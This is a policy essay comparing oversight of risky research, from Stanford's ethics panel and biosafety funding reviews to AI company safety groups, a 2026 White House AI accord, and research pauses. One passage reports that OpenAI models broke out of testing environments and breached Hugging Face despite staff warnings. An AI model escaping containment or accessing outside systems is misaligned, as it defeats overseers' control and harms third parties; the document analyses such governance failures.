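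The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund, so the panel does not review projects that will never happen. The panel's members came from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. They weigh the risks against the possible benefits, and can send comments back to the researchers several times, suggest collaborators or raise risks that the statement missed. They do not expect a team to remove every risk. The panel then makes a recommendation, which in rare cases may be to refuse funding, and the institute makes the final decision.

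In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all of the large grants and 29% of the small "seed" grants. Bernstein and colleagues analysed 35 seed-grant reviews and found that the most common issues were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and whether the data were representative.

In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews, they asked for more guidance on how to think through such issues. These results are encouraging for a compulsory procedure, but they are the researchers' own impressions. Researchers who hope for more grants from the same institute have some reason to speak well of its review panel, though it may have been easier to be frank with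 interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme. The survey also does not show whether the changes made any project less harmful.

The timing of the Stanford panel's review is probably the most useful part of its design. The panel sees a project while it is still easy to change. Some AI conferences ask authors to discuss the ethics of their work when they submit a paper, but by then the data, model and methods are fixed. The panel has less influence over researchers once they have the money, and none over work that the institute does not fund.

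A company that pays for its own research cannot enforce review by withholding an outside grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest withholding another scarce resource, such as approval to hire staff or interns. For a frontier developer, the natural choice would be computing time. If a team could not get processors for a large training run until a panel had finished reviewing its plan, the arrangement would be close to the Stanford system.

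### Safety groups at AI companies

Frontier developers already employ people to review models, but these reviews mostly cover finished or nearly finished models rather than plans. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework assigns this work to a Safety Advisory Group of employees. The group examines the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and the board of directors, which has a safety and security committee, can reverse their decision.

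Under Anthropic's framework of the same period, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", the executive in charge of applying the framework, decided whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors.

On paper, these company groups are weaker than a biosafety committee. A scientist may not start an experiment if the committee refuses approval, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Companies can also rewrite their own rules, while a university cannot relax the NIH Guidelines when they become inconvenient.

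### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia made a common promise about internal review in a short document they signed with President Trump at the White House. The document is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems during testing.

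*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four parts in order. The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI among the six. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House statement.

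| Part | What each company should have | What it agreed to do, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
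| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Under the U.S. Government policy, by contrast, a university that fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research can lose its current federal grants and up to five years' eligibility for new life-science funds.

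A company could meet every deadline without an auditor having tested anything, and even the dates are flexible. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to having minimum standards by the end of January, but says only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

The accord also covers less than a biosafety committee does. Monitoring starts with training, and none of its four parts requires anyone to approve a training run beforehand. Other developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

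Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people expect to follow it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". According to its text, the measures may eventually become law. Such a law would be easier to write if the companies had already tried the four parts and learned which ones work.

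### What insiders know and what they can stop

The best argument for reviewing research in-house is that insiders know the most. A biosafety officer knows which laboratory is careless with its waste. An engineer at an AI company can read the records of a test as it runs and ask a colleague what went wrong. Staff can also examine a half-trained model without waiting for a contract or a security clearance, which matters when the next version is only months away.

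OpenAI's troubles in 2026 support this point, but also show why knowledge is not enough. Its models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws in this way, and had failed to act on them.

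Months before the models got out, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

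An outside reviewer might not have noticed the weakness, so in that sense in-house review worked. But the two employees had neither the power to delay the tests nor a superior with less interest in the release date. The accord's board committee is supposed to help by giving the internal team directors to report to as well as executives. However, OpenAI's board already had a safety committee when the employees sent their warnings. A committee is of little use if bad news does not reach it or if its members are unwilling to delay a product.

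University committees have a milder version of the same conflict. Grants bring the university money and prestige, and members may someday need a favour from the colleague whose project they are reviewing. But one delayed grant rarely matters much to a university's finances, while a company may depend on a frontier model for most of its revenue. The community members of a biosafety committee also have no career at the institution to protect. The accord's nearest equivalent to these members is the external auditor.

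That auditor will have a conflict too, because the company chooses and pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them. It could also agree to examine only a narrow set of risks, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit commercially from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these gaps.

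A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. In an invented example, three audit firms each have an independent 70% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the company hires one at random, the chance that the flaw comes out is 70%. If it can get preliminary findings from all three and publish only the most favourable report, the flaw comes out only when all three find it, and the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Few companies would pay for three full audits, but they can learn a good deal about a firm's reputation from its other clients. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor's commentary, warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless there are rules for both.

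Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission pollution audits, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

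The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Audits of a model's safeguards would also be harder to recheck than measurements of a chimney's emissions, because two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. Still, most of the Gujarat arrangement would be easy to copy with six companies. They could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company under audit could assign the auditor and recheck part of the work.

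Desai proposes more modest rules that would require auditors to disclose their commercial ties before starting, state what they had left out, and have another body review the quality of their work. She also wants minimum qualifications, since someone who is good at attacking a model may know little about auditing a company's internal controls, and the reverse is just as likely. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards and could adopt such rules at those meetings, but they are due to hire their first auditors by December 31.

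## Funders as gatekeepers

A scientist who needs a government grant cannot choose who screens the proposal, whereas an AI company can choose its own auditor. The funding agency chooses the screener and can refuse the proposal before the work begins. American biosecurity policy has therefore relied heavily on funders to stop dangerous pathogen research, first under the P3CO framework of 2017 and now under the policy of July 2026.

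### How P3CO screening worked

In 2017 the White House advised federal departments to review the riskiest pathogen research before paying for it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its own procedure that year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the department's agencies look for risk, in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). At NIH, a proposal could go through five steps:

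1. Outside scientists judged its merit and noted any biohazards.
2. If they recommended it, NIH programme staff went through a checklist of safety issues. The agency also had to identify any work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
3. NIH referred such a proposal to HHS, with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
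4. An HHS group with members from several fields weighed the benefits, risks and safeguards, and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question.
5. NIH decided whether to fund the work.

The group's advice did not bind the funder, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The funder had to report its decision to HHS and the White House science office (Congressional Research Service, 2022). But the group saw only the proposals the funder sent it, so a proposal that NIH staff failed to recognise as needing review in the second step went ahead like any other grant.

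HHS lists only four projects that the group reviewed in the framework's history. Two were backlogged studies of how bird flu viruses spread through the air or between mammals. NIH had approved them after peer review in 2013, but the funding pause of October 2014 stopped the gain-of-function part of the work. NIH referred them to the group in 2018. The group found them acceptable with changes and concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. They received funding in 2019.

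The other two referrals came in 2019 and 2024. In both cases the group found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed, and NIH did not fund it. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project, which belonged to a network of influenza research centres, but none of the 2024 project. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2022 that the group had reviewed and approved three projects. It may have counted the 2019 project as approved because NIH funded the safer parts.

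The group was willing to object, but after the backlog was cleared, staff referred only two projects to it through routine screening in about six years. Perhaps American scientists proposed very little work of this kind, or avoided it because they expected a refusal. Staff may also have missed some projects. Four cases are not enough to show which explanation is right, because nobody kept a list of the proposals that staff considered but did not refer.

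Outsiders could not check the decisions the group did make. The two approvals became public only when *Science* reported them, according to an extract in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. HHS and NIH then named the projects but did not release the risk reviews. The work was planned for the two laboratories, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, that had set off the H5N1 dispute in 2011.

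### What the 2023 reviews found

In *Public Health Preparedness* (January 2023), GAO assessed the P3CO framework against five requirements that it also uses to judge the oversight of nuclear safety and of oil and gas: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce rules. It concluded that the framework did not fully meet them. HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal, and HHS could not be sure that it was seeing every proposal it should.

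GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for the phrase and publish more information about who reviewed the projects and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. As of December 2025, nearly three years later, it had not carried out either recommendation, according to GAO. The 2024 policy, which never took effect, would have defined the phrase.

GAO also found that the select-agent rules could not easily make up for a missed referral when a new disease appeared. Officials told the auditors that adding a virus like the one that causes Covid to the select-agent list would burden testing and treatment centres with reports and inspections during an emergency. The law lets HHS waive those requirements for at most 60 days.

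The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), or NSABB, objected to P3CO's criteria, warning that their emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could cause reviewers to overlook some research that might start a pandemic. The Covid virus, for example, killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected but still caused a global catastrophe, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) wrote in the *New York Times*. The board wanted the definition to include pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

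A written standard of the kind GAO wanted would make officials' decisions more consistent, but they could still leave a moderately virulent virus out of review every time. The NSABB's wider definition would cover that virus, but it would also create more borderline cases for officials to disagree about. P3CO needed both changes, but the government replaced it before making either.

### The 2026 procedure

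Under the July 2026 policy, the applicant makes the first decision. The lead scientist must attest in writing whether the proposal is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) or potential DGOF, and add an initial risk-benefit analysis if it may qualify. The agency asks for the full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks only if it is considering funding the proposal. Most applicants therefore don't have to write the longer document, since NIH turns down most proposals.

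The file then goes to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. After consulting the president's science and national security advisers, an agency head can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. To qualify, the research must be critical to national security, or be a direct result of a declared health or agricultural emergency and necessary for an effective response. Its potential benefits must also exceed its risks. This last condition is awkward because someone must judge the risks and benefits before requesting the review that is supposed to examine them.

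The ITPRB must publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details, and provide the names of its members. Those rules would meet part of GAO's request for openness. The members are to include government officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement.

The ITPRB also has a narrower task than the P3CO group, which could approve the enhancement of a dangerous virus if the benefits were large and the safeguards good. The new board recommends funding only for research that stays outside the definition of DGOF. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, notes that a plan for reducing risk cannot authorise DGOF. The two bird flu projects that HHS accepted in 2018 would probably fail this test today, however useful their results. The U.S. Government policy also states that such a plan is not a way to allow even potential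 DGOF, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure for deciding which potential DGOF projects to fund.

Experts disagree about the benefits that reviewers try to weigh. GAO asked eight specialists about research that makes pathogens more dangerous to people. Seven thought it had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses.

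NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, is only partly right in saying that agencies will no longer be able to grade their own homework (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026, a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*). A single agency can no longer review a risky proposal entirely by itself, but the funding agencies jointly set up the ITPRB, decide which proposals to send it, and make the final decision after it has reported.

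The board can audit up to a quarter of negative attestations, which partly remedies the problem of missed referrals. P3CO had no comparable provision. But NIH alone makes roughly 10,000 new research-project awards in a typical year, and a quarter of those would be 2,500 audits. A board of experts with other jobs will probably examine a much smaller share.

### Has the new system started?

The government does not appear to have published the ITPRB's membership or NIH's detailed guidance by early December 2026. The board was due within 90 days, by October 18 counting from the date on the policy or October 26 counting from its publication. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days (mid-November) in one part and 180 days (mid-January) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity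 Policy* page listed no such guidance in early September.

This delay matters most to scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 as possible DGOF research. There are 40 such projects, according to 虎嗅网, and they must wait until both the board and the guidance exist. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. The suspension of some others puzzled scientists because those projects study antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

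These suspensions are the best evidence so far that vague wording can forbid too much, because the 2025 order described DGOF in much the same terms as the new policy. Under that description, NIH stopped ten times as many projects as it had ever referred for review under P3CO. Some of the 40 projects may be dangerous, but it is hard to see how an experiment on antibodies alone could start an outbreak.

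Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious diseases. She also objects that researchers do experiments because they cannot predict the results, yet the policy asks them to attest to those results in advance. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that he would rather see money go into safer facilities and training. That would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

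Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another committee would fill. GAO's 2023 report gives a fair answer, since it found that nobody could be sure the right proposals were reaching review. But the ITPRB will fill that gap only if its members look for wrong attestations.

The policy could also permit too much, because applicants are the first to interpret its terms. An applicant can decide that a risk is not "substantial", or that the harm to society would not be "significant", and attest that the project is not covered. Marc Lipsitch thinks the policy could err in either direction. He had given the 2024 version an A minus for being clearer than earlier guidance, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported, but complained then that the public would learn too little about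 the risky projects.

Because the policy relies on scientists to judge their own projects, it could both delay safe work and miss dangerous work. A careful scientist may report a harmless tuberculosis project and lose months, or drop the idea, while a confident scientist may see no problem with a riskier project and not report it.

### How the European Union screens its grants

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires every applicant to complete a questionnaire on ethics, including the use of AI, and security, including whether someone could misuse the results. Independent experts then screen the ethics of proposals that the European Commission intends to fund, and examine the complicated ones in more depth. They can clear a project, refuse it, or clear it on conditions that become part of the grant contract. The Commission can order further checks during the project. Proposals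 that raise security concerns go to a separate review, which draws on experts from national governments.

In the European system, a project can raise a concern without belonging to a forbidden category, so the system does not depend on a definition as narrow as P3CO's or as contested as that of DGOF. A concern usually leads to a condition instead of a ban, which gives applicants less to lose by answering frankly. But the ethics experts also have to consider privacy, animal welfare and much else, so they may have little time for a rare but catastrophic risk. Like American reviewers, they begin with the applicant's own description.

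Neither system has much control over research that others fund. GAO found in 2023 that HHS had only limited oversight of privately funded research on enhanced pathogens. The 2026 policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, with a warning that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for future federal grants and contracts. A private laboratory that seeks neither can ignore the warning. Even a public funder may learn too late what its grantees are doing, as NIH did with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses.

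### Who could play the funder's part in AI

Companies and investors pay for nearly all frontier AI development, so a rule attached to public research grants would hardly affect it. Several other groups supply something developers need.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could withhold | What it mainly screens for now |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Processors for training | Export restrictions, sanctions, ability to pay |
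| Investors | Money for staff and data centres | Financial prospects and legal risk |
| Government buyers | Contracts | Price, security and, for language models, political neutrality |
| Insurers | Cover against claims | Security practices and likely losses |
| Public and charitable funders | Grants, time on public supercomputers | Scientific merit and, in some programmes, ethics |

Unlike most of these gatekeepers, NIH loses almost nothing by refusing a risky project, because it can spend the money on the next good proposal. It also reads a detailed plan before it pays. A cloud company that turns away a developer loses a very large customer. It usually knows how many processors the developer wants, but not what the new model is for.

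Still, computing suppliers have the strongest leverage at the right moment. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use for frontier training, and only a few companies can rent out enough of them, so a developer would struggle to replace a supplier that refused to serve it. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies verify their largest customers, keep records of their computing use and help governments enforce rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs those customers carry out. The department's proposal did not cover American developers, who train most of the leading models.

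The suppliers are also poor judges of the research. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have all invested in AI developers that they supply, and Google trains frontier models on chips of its own design. A developer that owns its data centre needs nobody's permission to start a run once the chips have arrived. It would make more sense for suppliers to check only that a qualified reviewer had approved the training plan. This would probably require a law, because all the large suppliers would have to start checking at once, or developers would move to those that did not.

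Investors can impose conditions when they care enough. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, on terms that let it pay much less if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. An investor could similarly promote safety by paying in instalments, releasing each one only after an outside review of the next training plan. But investors profit if the model comes out early, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. When several funds compete for a share in a popular company, the one with the fewest demands has an advantage.

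A government that buys AI has less reason to hurry a release and can write its demands into a contract. The American government already does this for another purpose. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the White House issued a memorandum on these "Unbiased AI Principles" that December. A contract could also require evidence that someone had reviewed a model's dangerous abilities before and during training.

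However, the money at stake is modest compared with what these companies raise or earn elsewhere. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Government buyers also usually get involved after a model exists. And a military buyer may want the same abilities that would worry a safety reviewer, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems.

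Insurers have more experience inspecting dangerous businesses. American law has required nuclear operators to carry liability cover since 1957, and their insurers inspect the plants. Frontier AI developers face no comparable general requirement, so a company that dislikes an insurer's demands can go without cover. Many insurers would also rather avoid the risk than study it, and since January 2026 standard American policy forms have offered them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay, which would not be true of a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen.

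Grants have little influence over frontier models but more over specialised ones. Many developers of AI models for biology are academics, who depend on public or charitable money and often on shared computers. Their funders could require a short risk statement before releasing money or computing time, as the Stanford panel does. Horizon Europe's questionnaires already cover AI and misuse. The American policy of July 2026 could have required similar answers from federally funded scientists who build such models, but it places almost no requirements on purely computational work.

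## Pauses and moratoria

A pause stops a whole kind of research, usually because nobody has agreed how to review it, whereas a funder that refuses a proposal stops only one project. Biologists and the US government have called four notable pauses since 1974, and the latest appears to still be in force.

| Pause | Who called it | What it covered | Whom it bound | Exemptions | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
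| 1974–75 | A committee of molecular biologists | Two types of recombinant-DNA experiment | Nobody | None | The Asilomar conference, after seven months |
| 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals | Nobody | None | The researchers' own announcement, after a year |
| 2014–17 | The White House | Strengthening influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Scientists seeking federal money | Urgent work, and most tests of natural viruses | P3CO, after 38 months |
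| Since May 2025 | The president | DGOF research on any infectious agent or toxin | Scientists with federal money | NIH accepts no requests | Due to end when agency guidance and the ITPRB exist |

### Two voluntary pauses

In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee wanted scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them, and it proposed an international meeting in early 1975.

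At that meeting, held at Asilomar in February 1975, the scientists replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, though a few still had to wait. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium. Nobody was checking, but few laboratories had mastered the technique and most of their researchers knew one another. An open letter could not have stopped Biopreparat, a secret organisation that the Soviet Union was setting up at the time and that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

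In January 2012, during the argument over whether to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu, the papers' lead authors and 37 other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live H5N1 viruses already shown to spread between ferrets.

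Sixty days was far too short, so the group extended the pause. Almost eight months later, three of the leading researchers called for work to resume because some countries had met the conditions for it. The group formally ended the pause in January 2013 but advised researchers in the United States or with US funding to wait for the US government's rules.

HHS issued those rules the next month. They set seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 research. Epstein considers the first the most important. It required that the virus be one that could also arise through natural evolution. Studying a virus that would never appear on its own does little to prepare anyone for a pandemic, and a pandemic of that virus could start only in the laboratory. Later American policies on pandemic pathogens, including P3CO, used the same basic design.

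### The funding pause of 2014–17

After the accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been measured. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 studies, replied that scientists could do the work safely and that unexpected results made its risks and benefits hard to assess.

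Scientists' estimates of the risk differed enormously. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch H5N1 study, replied that with his laboratory's precautions it would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. The U.S. government said the pause would last until a broad deliberative process produced a new policy, but set no end date.

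Researchers could continue testing natural viruses unless they expected the tests to strengthen the virus. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Scientists who already had funding were only encouraged to pause, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. They had good reason to comply, since most would need NIH funding again.

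According to HHS, NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and asked the scientists in charge to determine whether it applied to them. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later put the number of affected projects at 21 and said that ten of them, on flu or MERS, had received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Some MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice, which do not normally catch it, so that they could test treatments. The pause's original scope was probably too wide, since about half the affected projects deserved an exemption, but the exemptions limited the damage.

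During the pause, the government commissioned a risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor to support firm estimates of absolute risk. It found that only a few kinds of change would add much to the danger of a pandemic, chiefly ones that made a virus more transmissible or helped it evade existing immunity. Some gain-of-function work had benefits that other methods could not easily provide, such as vaccine strains that grow well. The study therefore identified which experiments warranted debate, but it did not settle the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

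The NSABB reached a similar conclusion a month later, finding that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review, and that scientists should not do some studies at all because the benefits could not justify the risks. It recommended judging a project by the pathogen it was likely to produce, whatever organism it started from. The White House adopted most of this as guidance in January 2017. HHS did not adopt the P3CO framework until December, which ended the pause for its own agencies. Epstein notes that the pause still applied to any other department without an equivalent review.

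The scope of the pause was also disputed. NIH decided that it did not cover a grant supporting experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers put spike proteins from various bat coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that critics regard this as a failure of the pause. But virologists complained that changing rules had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

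### The suspensions since May 2025

Executive Order 14292 led to a much broader pause. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for DGOF research. On June 18, 2025, NIH announced that it would terminate such work by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Researchers had 12 days to check their own projects for DGOF research that NIH had missed. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ruled out requests for exceptions, so researchers could not seek the kind of exemption that ten projects had received after 2014.

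At least 22 of the roughly 40 projects that NIH suspended that July were on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. NIH had flagged 12 of these because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. But most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used standard methods to identify which genes let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. A letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

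NIH and its critics largely agree on how harmless-looking projects got onto the list. Staff at the NIH institute for infectious diseases drew up a long list of candidates and then removed those they considered safe. Memoli put them back. The Treatment Action Group sees this as overruling the experts. NIH replied, in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff should not have made that judgement, because the final decision had to wait for the new policy. That approach would be reasonable for a pause of a few weeks, but this one has lasted well over a year, so the first rough list matters almost as much as a final decision.

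Some of the harshest critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses fitted the order's definition but were missing from the list. He accused the officials in charge of virology of deliberately failing to report them. Ebright offered no direct evidence of their motives, and a simpler explanation is that people read the definition differently. Godbold and colleagues report that both NIH's policy office and NIH-funded scientists had trouble applying the criteria consistently. Either way, the list could have been both too broad on bacteria and too narrow on viruses.

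In a letter led by ASM (2025), forty organisations representing scientists and biosafety specialists told NIH that the suspensions alarmed them. David Gillum, who works on research compliance at the University of Nevada, Reno, complained in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025) that the order had left a policy vacuum.

By early December 2026, the scientists whose projects were suspended had been waiting about 17 months, more than a quarter of a five-year grant. NIH has suspended at least a few more projects since the first 40, according to 虎嗅网. Work may not restart as soon as the pause ends, because NIH will then process the flagged projects under the new policy.

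### Mirror life

Scientists called for restraint much earlier in the case of mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. It could then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

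In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror cells in the journal *Science*. Some of them had been working towards making such cells. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not want to stop research on single mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

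The U.S. Government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 funding ban, in a one-line footnote. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against mirror-organism research, and some scientists thought a ban was premature.

There is a good case for acting this early, since no company sells a mirror organism and few careers depend on making one. The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly which steps lead to one. The footnote does not mention a cell's parts, and a laboratory could make mirror versions of them one at a time, each with a plausible medical purpose, until someone else could assemble them.

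### Why some pauses held

The first two pauses had no legal force but apparently held because only a few people could do the experiments. The 39 flu researchers included the leaders of both teams that had made H5N1 spread between ferrets. A colleague who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result unnoticed.

The two later pauses relied instead on a shared funder. This gave the US government influence over research abroad, because the terms of American grants apply wherever the work takes place. The National Academies cite the NIH-funded H5N1 researchers in the Netherlands as an example.

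The scope of a pause also affected how easily scientists could tell whether it covered their work. In 1974, a scientist could tell fairly easily whether an experiment joined viral DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself in bacteria. In 2014, scientists had to predict what a virus would do, but only for three kinds of virus. The 2025 order covered every infectious agent and toxin, and the disputes over NIH's list followed.

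All four pauses had a stated purpose or condition for ending, but the two that scientists called themselves were much shorter. Those scientists were losing research time and could help decide when to resume, so they had a strong reason to settle the rules quickly. Scientists who control their own pause may also end it too soon. In 2014 and 2025, officials wrote the policy while the scientists' work was on hold. The 2025 order set a deadline of 120 days, but the suspension simply continued when the government missed it. A deadline would be more effective if the lowest-risk projects could restart automatically once it passed.

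### The 2023 letter on AI

The best-known call for an AI pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter asked developers to use the pause to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not pause.

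No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company was following its own schedule. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

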